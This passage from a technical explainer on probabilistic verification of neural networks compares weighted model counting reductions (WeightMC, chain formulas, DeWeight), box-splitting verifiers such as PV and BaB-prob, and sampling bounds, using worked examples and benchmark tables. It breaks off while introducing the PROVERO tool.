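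The failing inputs of f₂, 001 and 011, show how a constraint separates solutions. They differ only in x₂. A random subset includes x₂ half the time, and the constraint then keeps exactly one of them. Otherwise it keeps both or neither with equal probability, so either way it keeps one on average.

Any two solutions differ in at least one bit, so the same argument applies to them. Whether one remains is therefore independent of whether the other does, and the variance of the number remaining is no larger than its average. If the average is 40, Chebyshev's inequality gives at most a 13% chance that the number differs from 40 by more than a factor of 1.8. Repeating the process and taking the median makes a large error much less likely.

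The XOR constraints use only input variables, and each time the solver finds a solution, the counter excludes every other solution with the same input. The auxiliary variables therefore cause no double counting.

### Why unequal weights are a problem

Chakraborty and colleagues adapted this method to weights in a counter called WeightMC, which adds up the weights of the remaining solutions instead of counting them. The estimate can be far off when a few solutions have most of the weight. Suppose one failing input accounts for half of the total. It satisfies ten XOR constraints only about once in 1,000 tries, so the estimate is usually about half the true value and occasionally hundreds of times too high.

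WeightMC avoids this by adding fewer constraints, so that no single solution can dominate the sum. It divides the total weight of the remaining solutions by the largest weight of any solution, and stops adding constraints when the result is at most a fixed limit. For NPAQ's default settings of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 46, and WeightMC repeats the process 137 times.

If all weights are equal, a total of 46 means 46 solutions. If most of the remaining solutions have the smallest weight, the number of solutions can reach 46 times the tilt, and the SAT solver has to find every one. Dudek and colleagues ruled out WeightMC for the NPAQ formulas for this reason. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, their bound on the tilt is at least 2⁶⁶, so the solver might have to find 3 × 10²¹ solutions in a single round.

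This bound is much too high for the robustness formulas because it compares the most and least likely of all possible inputs. The solutions of a robustness formula all lie within five flips of one image, so any two differ by at most ten flips. Each flip doubles or halves the weight, so the tilt among the solutions is at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024. WeightMC accepts any valid bound from the user and might have solved some of these formulas with this smaller bound. The objection to WeightMC is stronger for the trojan and fairness formulas, which have no limit on distance.

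For large tilts, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest dividing the solutions into groups with similar weights and counting each group separately. If every bit has weight 2/3, for example, all inputs with the same number of ones have the same weight. The extra constraints that define the groups are pseudo-Boolean, and Dudek and colleagues cite evidence that this approach scales poorly. They also tried WISH, an algorithm that looks for the heaviest solution that satisfies the XOR constraints, but it solved none of their formulas.

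### Chain formulas

Another way to handle unequal weights is to remove them. *From Weighted to Unweighted Model Counting* (Chakraborty, Fried, Meel and Vardi, 2015) does this by replacing each weighted solution with several unweighted ones. For example, a solution of weight 3 becomes three solutions of weight 1, so an unweighted counter can compute the total.

The extra solutions come from a chain formula, which has exactly k satisfying assignments over m new variables a₁, …, aₘ. The m-bit binary form of k determines the formula. From left to right, each variable is followed by "or" if its bit is 1 and "and" if it is 0, until the variable for the last bit that is 1, which ends the formula.

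Take k = 10 and m = 4. In binary, 10 is 1010, so the chain formula is

a₁ ∨ (a₂ ∧ a₃).

If a₁ is true, the other three variables can take any values, which gives eight solutions. If a₁ is false, a₂ and a₃ must both be true and a₄ is free, which gives two more. In general, each "or" adds the power of two for its bit and each "and" adds nothing, like the 1s and 0s in binary notation.

The 2015 method works for dyadic weights, which are fractions whose denominator is a power of two. To give x the weight k/2ᵐ, it adds the constraint

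x ↔ (the chain formula for k).

Now x is true in k of the 2ᵐ assignments to the new variables and false in the others. Dividing the unweighted count by 2ᵐ once for each weighted variable gives the weighted count.

Other weights have to be rounded. With three new variables per bit, the nearest available weights to 0.9 and 0.1 are 7/8 and 1/8. The computed failure probabilities for the three-bit networks are then 0.055 for f, 0.0625 for f₂ and 0.383 for h, while the correct values are 0.045, 0.05 and 0.405. These errors are moderate, but they could be larger for networks with more bits.

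### Any fraction

Dudek and colleagues removed the need for rounding in a tool called DeWeight. For a weight of p/q, they use one chain formula when x is true and another when it is false:

x → (the chain formula for p),

¬x → (the chain formula for q − p).

There are now p solutions with x true and q − p with x false, so x is true in exactly p/q of them. Both formulas can use the same new variables, since x is never true and false at once. The number of new variables is the smallest m for which 2ᵐ is at least as large as both p and q − p. (If a chain formula needs all 2ᵐ assignments, it is simply "true".) The weighted count is then

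W(F) = (number of solutions of the new formula) / (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ).

In the three-bit example, the weights are 9/10, 1/10 and 1/2. The first two bits need four new variables each, because 9 lies between 2³ and 2⁴. The third needs none, because both of its values already have one solution. For x₁, the clauses are

(¬x₁ ∨ a₁ ∨ a₂), (¬x₁ ∨ a₁ ∨ a₃), (¬x₁ ∨ a₁ ∨ a₄),

(x₁ ∨ a₁), (x₁ ∨ a₂), (x₁ ∨ a₃), (x₁ ∨ a₄).

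When x₁ is true, the first line requires either a₁ or all three of the others, which gives 8 + 1 = 9 solutions. When x₁ is false, the second line forces all four to be true, which gives one solution. There is one solution when x₂ is true and nine when it is false.

| Failing input x₁x₂x₃ | Solutions from x₁, x₂ and x₃ | Networks that fail on it |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1 × 9 × 1 = 9 | f, f₂ |
| 011 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | f₂ |
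| 101 | 9 × 9 × 1 = 81 | h |

The new formula therefore has 9 solutions for f, 10 for f₂ and 81 for h. Dividing these counts by the product of the denominators, 10 × 10 × 2 = 200, gives the exact probabilities 0.045, 0.05 and 0.405.

If the unweighted counter is approximate, its (ε, δ) guarantee carries over to the probability, because the denominator is exact. The new variables have to be in the projection set, because a counter that projected them away would return the unweighted counts, 1, 2 and 1.

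### DeWeight on the NPAQ formulas

Dudek and colleagues tested both reductions on NPAQ's 1,056 formulas, using the approximate counter ApproxMC with NPAQ's default settings. They discarded 126 formulas with no solutions, which left 930. Each run had one processor core, 4 GB of memory and eight hours.

| Weights on the input bits | New variables per bit, DeWeight | New variables per bit, dyadic | Solved by DeWeight | Solved by dyadic method |
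|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 for every bit | 1 | 2 | 622 (67%) | 489 (53%) |
| Random multiples of 0.1 | 2.44 on average | 2.11 on average | 394 (42%) | 108 (12%) |

DeWeight is clearly the better method here because it computes with the exact weights and still solves more formulas. In the first experiment, the dyadic method solved only one formula that DeWeight did not, and when Dudek and colleagues allowed it three new variables per bit instead of two, it solved none.

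The number of new variables does not fully explain the difference, because DeWeight uses more of them in the second experiment yet solves over three times as many formulas. Dudek and colleagues suspect that DeWeight's chain formulas are easier for ApproxMC, which spends over 99% of its time in the SAT solver. The 2019 version of Ganak, an exact counter, solved none of the formulas in either experiment.

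When every input bit has weight 2/3 for 1 and 1/3 for 0, the dyadic method has to use 3/4 and 1/4 instead. Dudek and colleagues calculate that this can make the result wrong by a factor of at least 1.76 × 10⁸ for every formula. This factor comes from an input whose bits are all 0. Each bit contributes 1/4 instead of 1/3, which is too low by a factor of 4/3. The smallest networks have 66 input bits, so the weight of the whole input is too low by a factor of (4/3)⁶⁶, or about 1.76 × 10⁸.

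This worst case arises only if all the failing weight belongs to that one input. Inputs with more ones have smaller errors. A typical input under these weights has 44 ones and 22 zeros, and the dyadic method gives it about a third of its correct weight. If every input fails, the errors cancel and both methods give 1.

### Probabilities of 10⁻⁵⁰

Dudek and colleagues plot the results of the first experiment on a probability scale that goes down to 10⁻⁵⁰. The values can be this small because they are joint probabilities. For a robustness formula, the result is the probability that a random image lies within a few flips of one particular digit and that the network misclassifies it, so a small value does not mean that the network rarely misclassifies images near that digit.

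Suppose the digit has 20 ones and 80 zeros. With a weight of 2/3 for each one and 1/3 for each zero, its probability is 2²⁰/3¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴². The images within two flips of it have a total probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁸. If a tenth of this probability belonged to misclassified images, DeWeight would report about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, and the conditional probability of failure would be 10%. The reported value is so small mostly because the weights describe random images in which about two thirds of the pixels are 1, and a digit is very unlikely under that distribution.

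Conditioning would also reduce the dyadic method's error if the user computed the denominator with the same rounded weights. For two images within five flips of a given image, rounding changes their relative weights by a factor of at most (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58. This bound is much smaller than 10⁸ but still far too large to be useful.

### The cost of realistic noise

Dudek and colleagues say that DeWeight works well only when the projection set has up to about 100 variables, not counting those DeWeight adds, and the weights have few decimal places. They suggest a limit of about three decimal places, although their experiments use at most one.

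Even simple noise needs longer weights than those in the experiments. If each pixel flips with probability 1/100, then p = 1 and q − p = 99, which takes seven new variables per pixel because 99 lies between 2⁶ and 2⁷. A 100-pixel image therefore needs 700 new variables, compared with 100 in the first experiment and about 244 in the second.

The number of XOR constraints would also be much larger. The denominators multiply to 100¹⁰⁰, or about 2⁶⁶⁴. If the probability of failure is 3.4%, the lower estimate for ARCH1, the new formula has about 2⁶⁵⁹ solutions. ApproxMC would need about 650 constraints to reduce them to a manageable number, and each would involve about 400 of the 800 variables in the projection set. With weights of 2/3, the same 561 failures within two flips of an image with 20 ones would give only about 2³¹ solutions, and about 25 constraints would be enough. The published running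 times may therefore be of little use for predicting how DeWeight would perform on noise.

There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- If all pixels have the same flip probability, the separate counts for each distance described earlier need no new variables.
- A pixel that almost never flips can be fixed at its original value. If its flip probability is 3 in 10 million, representing it exactly as 3/10,000,000 would take 24 new variables, while fixing it changes the probability of failure by at most 3 in 10 million.
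- A simpler fraction may be close enough to the intended weight.

Dudek and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the simpler fraction. It starts with 0/1 and 1/1 and repeatedly combines the two fractions on either side of the target by adding their numerators and their denominators. For a weight of 4/25, or 0.16, this produces 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/7. With three new variables, the best choice is 1/6, or about 0.167, while the nearest dyadic weight is 1/8, or 0.125. Representing 4/25 exactly would take five new variables.

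Low noise limits the saving. With six new variables instead of seven, the smallest possible flip probability is 1/65, or about 1.5%. On a 100-pixel image, using 1.5% instead of 1% lowers the chance of no flips from 37% to 21%.

Correlated inputs are probably even harder. The earlier model, in which each pixel depends on two neighbours, has 361 chance variables before DeWeight adds any.

Li and colleagues use a different reduction, which rounds the weight of a whole assignment down to a power of two instead of rounding each bit separately. The error is therefore less than a factor of two, however many bits there are. To reduce it further, they combine T independent copies of the problem. The total weight of the combined problem is the original total raised to the power T, so taking the Tth root of the answer also takes the Tth root of the error. With ten copies, a factor of two becomes about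 1.07. They tested the method on road networks and supply chains. For a neural network, the formula would have to contain ten copies of the encoded network, which could easily add more work than the rounding saves.

### Counters in 2025 and 2026

Counters have improved since the DeWeight experiments, but few of the published results concern formulas with both weights and projection. Fichte and Hecher list 40 counters and mark only three (c2d, D4 and GPMC) as able to handle both. The annual Model Counting Competition added a track for this combination in 2022. In 2023, GPMC solved 82 of the track's formulas, D4 solved 72, and another counter, DPMC, solved 39. *Model Counting Competition 2024* (2024), an archive of the programs entered that year, includes the same track.

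Bryant notes that in 2020 the competition's judges accepted a weighted count within 10% of the reference answer, though they later tightened the tolerance to 0.1%. A probability of failure rarely needs to be more accurate than that, but comparing two nearly equal networks might require more accuracy.

Ganak solved none of the weighted NPAQ formulas in 2020, but Ganak2 is a much newer version. Soos and Meel (2025) report in *Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* that Ganak2 solved 1,121 of 1,600 formulas from past competitions within an hour each, compared with 1,032 for the best earlier approach. The Python package *pyganak* makes it easy to use Ganak with a separate weight for each literal. It calculates in high precision but returns a double-precision Python float, so a final answer far below 10⁻³⁰⁸ comes back as zero.

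Xu and colleagues instead split an exact count across many processors. When one processor runs out of work, it takes over an unexplored branch from another. They report that speed grows almost in proportion to the number of processors. Their algorithm computes an unweighted count, but it adds and multiplies at the same points as a weighted counter, so extending it to weights should be fairly simple. Adding processors will not help enough if the number of branches grows exponentially with the size of the network.

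The best counter also depends on the kind of model. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares counters on 3,194 verification problems about ensembles of decision trees. The exact counter Ganak solved 721 of them and the approximate counter ApproxMC solved 579, whereas approximate counting did better on binarized networks. XCount, a specialised counter, solved 1,552 of the tree ensemble problems.

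The most promising improvement for weighted neural network problems may be to combine DeWeight with a newer unweighted counter, such as the one by Yang and colleagues that keeps each neuron as a single constraint. Chain formulas add only a few ordinary clauses per input bit, so they should fit into that encoding with little change. The XOR constraints would still have to cover all the new variables, of which there are seven per pixel for 1% noise.

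## Continuous inputs

So far every input has been a string of bits, but many networks take measurements, such as speeds and angles, that can have any value in a range. When infinitely many inputs fail, a verifier can measure how much of the input space they fill, or integrate a probability density over them, instead of counting them. The density weights these inputs as literal weights do bit strings.

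### Volume as a uniform count

Suppose a network takes one input x, between −3 and 3, and outputs max(0, x − 1). It fails when the output is above 1, which happens exactly when x is above 2. The failing inputs fill one unit of a range six units long, or 16.7%. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 100 of the 601 values are above 2, which is nearly the same share (16.6%). Volume (length for one input, area for two) is therefore the continuous form of the uniform count. The failing share of the volume equals the probability of failure if all values in the range are equally likely.

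Suppose instead that x follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cut off at −3 and 3. The probability of failure is then about 2.1%, nearly eight times lower.

Volume also depends on the chosen range. If x can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the failing share rises to 40%, while the normal distribution still gives about 2.3%. When inputs are counted, the grid's spacing also affects the share. Floating-point numbers are denser near zero, so counting the double-precision numbers between −3 and 3 gives a failing share of only 0.02%.

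In *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), Marzari, Corsi and colleagues define the uniform case for general neural networks. The problem is to count the inputs that meet both a given condition on the inputs and a condition that describes a violation. Dividing this count by the number of inputs that meet the first condition gives the violation rate. They assume an evenly spaced grid, although their method would also work on a continuous range.

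The exact algorithm needs only an ordinary yes/no verifier. It first checks whether a region contains a failing input. If not, the whole region is safe. It then checks whether the region contains a safe input. If not, the whole region fails. If the region contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half.

Marzari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete. The exact algorithm took between 196 and 234 minutes on three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. On similar networks with five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. A randomised version took about two hours on the five-input networks and gave ranges less than five percentage points wide, with at least 99% confidence.

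### Weighted model integration

Weighted model integration (WMI) extends weighted model counting to formulas that contain both true/false variables and linear inequalities, such as x + y ≤ 1. Each assignment makes every true/false variable and every inequality either true or false. The inputs that match an assignment form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. For a formula Δ and a weight function w, Morettin and colleagues give the definition

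WMI(Δ, w) = Σ ∫ w(x) dx,

where the sum runs over the assignments that satisfy Δ and each integral covers the polytope for one assignment. If there are no continuous variables, the integrals disappear and the sum is an ordinary weighted count.

Their worked example has two continuous variables, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and one true/false variable, A. The formula requires x + y ≤ 1 whenever A is true. The weight is the product of two factors. The first is x if x + y ≤ 1 and 1 otherwise, and the second is 1 if A is true and y otherwise.

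| A | x + y ≤ 1 | Weight | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | x | 1/6 |
| false | true | xy | 1/24 |
| false | false | y | 1/3 |

The fourth combination, with A true and x + y above 1, violates the formula. For the first integral, integrating over x from 0 to 1 − y with y fixed gives (1 − y)²/2, and integrating that over y gives 1/6. The three integrals add up to 13/24.

Because the weights do not integrate to 1, we divide by this total to get probabilities. For example, x + y ≤ 1 holds with probability (1/6 + 1/24) / (13/24) = 5/13, or about 38%. If every weight were 1, each of the three regions would contribute its area, 1/2, and this probability would be 2/3.

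WMI suits networks with ReLU neurons, which output max(0, h) for a weighted sum h. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on (h above 0) and which are off, the network is a linear function, so linear inequalities describe its failures exactly. The single neuron in the one-input network above is off when x is at most 1, and the network then outputs 0 and never fails. When the neuron is on, the output is x − 1 and the network fails for x above 2. WMI therefore integrates the density from 2 to 3.

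Most exact WMI solvers need the density to be a piecewise polynomial, so a user with a normal distribution has to approximate it. A crude approximation can be badly wrong in the tails, where failures often lie. For example, a triangular density that peaks at 0 and falls to zero at −3 and 3 gives a failure probability of 1/18, or 5.6%, more than two and a half times the correct figure. A higher-degree polynomial would be closer, and the time needed to integrate it exactly grows only polynomially with the degree.

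### A requirement with a threshold

Morettin and colleagues build a requirement from four parts: a precondition on the input, a postcondition on the output, an input distribution and a threshold k. The system meets the requirement if

P(postcondition | precondition) ≥ k.

The postcondition here describes correct behaviour, so 1 − k is the highest acceptable probability of failure. The left-hand side is a ratio of two weighted model integrals, just as a conditional probability for bits is a ratio of two weighted counts.

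Setting k = 1 comes close to ordinary verification, but it still permits failures with zero probability, such as a failure at a single point on a continuous line. Sometimes only a lower threshold is workable. Any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. If inputs can fall near the boundary, even rarely, the classifier cannot satisfy a rule that no small change ever alters the label.

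In the first experiment, a network with two hidden layers of eight neurons predicts whether a person earns over $35,000 from weekly hours, hourly wage and years of experience. The researchers generated the data, once with a wage penalty for women and once without, and learned a population model from each version. The network reached about 90% accuracy on both. Raising a feature should raise the predicted score, but without the penalty it failed to do so in about 20% of cases, measured uniformly. With the penalty, the network followed this rule, but its predictions became much less equal between women and men as accuracy improved, even though sex was not an input.

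The second experiment tested local robustness on a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. A test point met the requirement if an input drawn from within a given distance of it had less than a 10% chance of changing the label. At a distance of 0.2, 72 of 100 test points had no label changes nearby, 16 had some but met the requirement, and 12 did not meet it. A yes/no verifier would have rejected all 28 points with any label changes nearby.

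They also compared the same network with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. For 78 of the 100 points, the two models agreed on every input within a distance of 0.1. For another ten, they disagreed on less than 10% of the inputs within that distance. Most verifiers handle only one kind of model, so they could not make this comparison.

Some of the checks were slow even though these models are very small. In the robustness test at a distance of 0.2, points with no failures took less than two minutes on average, but points that did not meet the requirement took 84 minutes. Starting with the most promising parts of the space and stopping as soon as the partial sum crossed the threshold reduced the 84 minutes to 46.

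The number of polytopes and the difficulty of integrating over them limit the method. 96 neurons have up to 2⁹⁶ combinations of on and off, although most match no input. Even computing the volume of a polytope exactly is NP-hard, and the difficulty grows with the number of inputs, which is why Morettin and colleagues used only three inputs.

### Splitting the input space into boxes

Integration is much easier over boxes, which give each input its own range. FairSquare already used boxes for fairness checks, and Boetius and colleagues combine them with branch and bound, a standard technique in yes/no verifiers. Their verifier, PV, works as follows:

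1. Start with one undecided box that contains every input. The probability of failure is somewhere between 0 and 1.
2. Choose the undecided box with the highest probability. (In practice PV processes many boxes at once.)
3. Compute bounds on the network's output over that box. If they prove that every input in it fails, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If they prove that every input is safe, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
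4. If the bounds prove neither, split the box in two along one input.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the bounds on the probability are tight enough to answer the question.

Step 3 uses bound propagation, which carries a range of values through the network layer by layer. In the simplest version, interval arithmetic, an input between 0 and 1.5 makes x − 1 lie between −1 and 0.5, so max(0, x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.5. The example network fails only when its output is above 1, so this whole box is safe.

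Interval arithmetic can give ranges that are too wide because it doesn't account for inputs that neurons share. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. PV uses CROWN, which bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs so that such terms can cancel. The resulting ranges are usually narrower but still certain to contain the true output.

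The table uses the example network, with x drawn from the normal distribution between −3 and 3. Each row splits the undecided box at its midpoint.

| Split at | Newly decided box | Its probability | Still undecided | Bounds on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | – | −3 to 3 | 0% to 100% |
| 0 | −3 to 0, safe | 50.0% | 0 to 3 | 0% to 50% |
| 1.5 | 0 to 1.5, safe | 43.4% | 1.5 to 3 | 0% to 6.6% |
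| 2.25 | 2.25 to 3, fails | 1.1% | 1.5 to 2.25 | 1.1% to 6.6% |
| 1.875 | 1.5 to 1.875, safe | 3.7% | 1.875 to 2.25 | 1.1% to 2.9% |
| 2.0625 | 2.0625 to 2.25, fails | 0.7% | 1.875 to 2.0625 | 1.8% to 2.9% |

After five splits, the verifier has proved that the failure probability, whose true value is 2.1%, lies between 1.8% and 2.9%. If the requirement allowed failures 5% of the time, the verifier could have stopped after four splits.

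Whether a box is safe does not depend on the distribution, so a user who changes the distribution can keep the decided boxes and only needs to add up their new probabilities. Under the uniform distribution, for example, the final boxes give bounds of 15.6% and 18.8%. The bounds may be loose if the new distribution puts a lot of probability on the undecided boxes, but the verifier can then split those boxes further.

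Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true probability if outputs exactly on the boundary between safe and failing have zero probability. The method may still never reach a yes/no answer if the true probability exactly equals the threshold.

Convergence can be very slow. With one input there is only one undecided box at a time, but with n inputs the boundary between safe and failing inputs is a surface with n − 1 dimensions. Halving the width of the boxes along it roughly halves the undecided probability but takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes, which is 16 times as many for five inputs and 256 times as many for nine. For a 784-pixel image, splitting just once along every pixel would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

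### The probability of a box

If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. A standard normal variable lies between 0 and 1 with probability 0.341 and between −1 and 1 with probability 0.683. A box with these two sides therefore has probability 0.341 × 0.683, or about 0.233. The computation takes one multiplication per input.

Correlation can't simply be ignored. Two independent standard normal inputs are both above 2 about 0.05% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.9 this happens about 1.3% of the time. There is no simple formula for the probability of a box under correlated normal inputs. Boetius and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the correlated inputs z as a linear function of independent standard normal inputs x:

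z = Ax + μ,

where μ is the mean and A is a matrix chosen so that AAᵀ is the covariance matrix of z. The verifier adds this function to the front of the network as an extra layer and splits the space of x instead of z. For a correlation of 0.9, one choice is z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.9x₁ + 0.436x₂.

The extra layer adds almost no computation, but it can make more splits necessary. Suppose a network fails when z₂ is above 2. With independent inputs, one split along z₂ would separate the failures exactly. In the new variables, the failure condition is 0.9x₁ + 0.436x₂ > 2, and its boundary is a slanted line that can only be approximated with many small boxes. A precondition that limits z to a box also becomes a slanted region in x, and the verifier has to bound its probability as well.

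The probability of a box under a mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the components, so correlations that come from a mixture need no extra layer.

### Results on five to nine inputs

The usual test for these methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One standard property concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and a network violates it by giving "clear of conflict" the top score. Boetius and colleagues computed bounds on the violation rate under a uniform distribution and compared them with the results of ProVe_SLR, an exact counter that came after #DNN-Verification and shares some of its authors.

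| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

PV is very useful for someone who only needs to know that the rate is below 5%, since it can show this in ten seconds for all three networks. It is less good at measuring the probability of a rare failure precisely. After an hour on network 4,9, its upper bound is still over three times the lower one. Approximate counters are better suited to this because their error is proportional to the probability, but unlike PV's bounds, their guarantee can fail in some runs.

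On the other two networks, increasing the time from one minute to one hour narrowed the range by a factor of about 2.6. The rule that halving the uncertainty takes 16 times as many boxes predicts a factor of about 2.8.

PV's best-known speed comparison is with SpaceScanner, an earlier verifier that divides the input space into polytopes. Boetius and colleagues took 25 reference inputs for one ACAS Xu network and let the first two inputs vary by up to 5% of their range. They then computed bounds on the probability of each of the five possible advisories, for 125 problems in total. PV took 21 seconds on average, with a median of 6 and a maximum of 209. SpaceScanner's reported average was 33 minutes, on better hardware.

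The comparison behind the factor of 94 was limited to two-dimensional problems, since only two of the five inputs varied. The reference inputs also differed, because the ACAS Xu training data is not public and Boetius and colleagues had to draw theirs at random. Still, the choice of inputs alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The income benchmark MiniACSIncome shows how PV's running time changes with the number of inputs. Its eight main problems use one to eight discrete features, so a program could also check every possible combination of values. There are 2 combinations with one feature, about 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. Checking them all was faster with up to three features, and PV was faster with more. PV solved each problem with up to seven features in less than 30 minutes but exceeded the time limit with eight.

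Network size made little difference on the four-feature problem, even with 10,000 neurons. However, the larger networks were no more accurate than the small ones and may have learned equally simple boundaries, so a network whose task requires 10,000 neurons could be much harder to verify.

Choosing better places to split can reduce the number of boxes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first runs the network on random inputs and keeps mostly those whose outputs lie near the boundary between safe and failing. It then fits a regression tree to these samples and uses the tree's leaves as the new boxes, which it calls probabilistic hulls. CROWN then determines whether each box is safe. The samples affect only where the boxes are split, so a bad sample can slow the method down but can't make the bounds wrong.

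They tested nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. Their lower and upper bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, a verifier that tracks sets of inputs through ReLU networks, took 145 to 747 seconds and left gaps of 4.6 to 12.0 points. Basic branch and bound, which always splits the longest side of a box, reached the two-hour time limit on all nine networks. Boetius and colleagues normally run PV with a rule that estimates which split would help most, which makes it stronger than this basic version, so the experiment does not show that hulls are faster than PV.

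A rocket-landing controller with nine inputs was much harder. For four combinations of network and property, Li and colleagues got gaps of 8, 23, 27 and 65 percentage points, compared with 36 to 83 for ProbStar. With a gap of 65 points, we learn very little about whether the rocket will land safely. Li and colleagues' method stops splitting a box once its probability is below 0.001, so at least 650 undecided boxes must have remained in that case. The method took only 13 to 34 seconds on these problems, and a lower limit would presumably have narrowed the gaps but taken longer.

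### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Boxes are impractical for most problems with hundreds of inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead divides the input space by whether a neuron is on or off. In the one-input example, a single split solves the problem. If the neuron is off, the network is safe. If it is on, the output is exactly x − 1, and the probability of failure is the probability that x is above 2.

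Larger networks need more splits. After each split, the method computes linear bounds on the output and on the neurons that are still undecided. Each bound on the probability of failure within a branch is then the probability that a set of linear inequalities holds. Once every neuron in the branch is fixed as on or off, the upper and lower bounds on this probability are equal. The number of splits depends mainly on how many neurons can switch under the given noise, and not directly on the number of inputs.

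Splitting on neurons makes the regions polytopes again, and their probabilities are hard to compute. Boetius and colleagues gave this as the reason that such splitting is difficult for probabilistic verification. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimate the probabilities from random samples. They report confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems, but this is a statistical guarantee, while PV's bounds hold with certainty.

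Their experiments add normally distributed noise to a correctly classified input and test whether the network's answer stays correct at least 95% of the time. Each method had 120 seconds per problem. They tried two rules for choosing the next neuron, and the table gives the better result.

| Networks | Inputs | Solved by PV | Solved by BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 100% | 95.0% |
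| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| MNIST digits, 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 33.3% | 100% |
| MNIST digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 6.7% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, residual networks | 3,072 | 7.0% | 57.0% |

BaB-prob is clearly better on the sets with 30 or more inputs, and PV is better on the two sets with four or five. Success rates on images are high partly because a method only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 95%, so it can stop while its bounds are still far apart. If the noise is small enough, the first set of bounds may be enough to decide without any splits, which is probably how PV solved the image problems that it did.

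The noise in these tests surrounds one image at a time. Low-dimensional methods can also help with a distribution over all the images that a camera might record, if a generative network produces the images from a few numbers. The aircraft taxiing networks, for example, control a plane from camera images but have only four inputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that two of these give the plane's position and heading, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. A generative network turns the four numbers into an image, which goes to the controller. A verifier can treat the generator and the controller as one network and put a probability distribution on the four numbers. The accuracy of the result depends on the generator, since the analysis leaves out every image that the generator cannot produce.

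### No contest for probabilities yet

VNN-COMP 2026, the yes/no contest described at the start, scored no probabilistic questions among its 3,618 problems. Two of the entrants, NNV and its successor n2v, include methods with probabilistic guarantees, but in the contest these could only help produce a yes/no answer.

A major 2026 update to VNN-LIB, the contest's specification language, lets developers express properties that involve several copies of a network, which some fairness questions need. The additions that Ladner and colleagues list do not include a way to state an input distribution or a probability threshold, so developers of probabilistic verifiers have no common format for exchanging problems.

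Without a shared contest, each research group chooses its own problems, time limits and competitors. PV solved 92.5% of the ACAS Xu problems chosen by Wang and Tsiotras within two minutes each. In two hours, the basic version of the same approach solved none of those chosen by Li and colleagues. The two groups used different noise, stopping rules and versions of the algorithm, so their results cannot be combined into a ranking.

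## When random sampling is the better tool

The simplest way to estimate a probability of failure is to draw random inputs, run the network on each one and record how often it fails. This requires no formula, weights or access to the network's internals. It works for a network of any size and any distribution a program can draw from, such as the outputs of a camera simulator or generative model, or a log of past cheques. Counting and branch and bound are worth the computation they require mainly when failures are rare or the answer must be certain.

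### How many samples

Suppose a tester draws n independent inputs and the network fails on a fraction p̂ of them. If the true probability of failure is p, Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so n = ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,400 samples. This number does not depend on the size of the network, the number of inputs or the shape of the distribution. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

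Most of NPAQ's robustness questions were easy by this standard, since the average failure rates lay between 10% and 39%. NPAQ left 17 ARCH4 images unfinished at five flips. Testing 18,400 random variants of each would estimate each failure rate to within one percentage point. This would take about 313,000 runs of a small network, which would probably finish in seconds. By comparison, if the true rate is 38.7%, NPAQ's default guarantee only places the estimate between 21.5% and 69.7%.

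Sampling also does well against branch and bound when certainty is not essential. After an hour on one ACAS Xu network, PV had bounded the violation rate between 1.12% and 1.75%. Running the network on about 186,000 random inputs gives an interval of the same width with 95% confidence.

Conditional probabilities are easy to estimate by sampling if the condition is common, because the tester can discard every input that doesn't meet it. If 10% of inputs meet the condition, this takes ten draws on average for each input kept.

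### Testing against a limit

A tester who only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit can often stop much sooner. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool for this called PROVERO. The user chooses a limit θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. The design aims for two guarantees:

- if p ≤ θ, PROVERO answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
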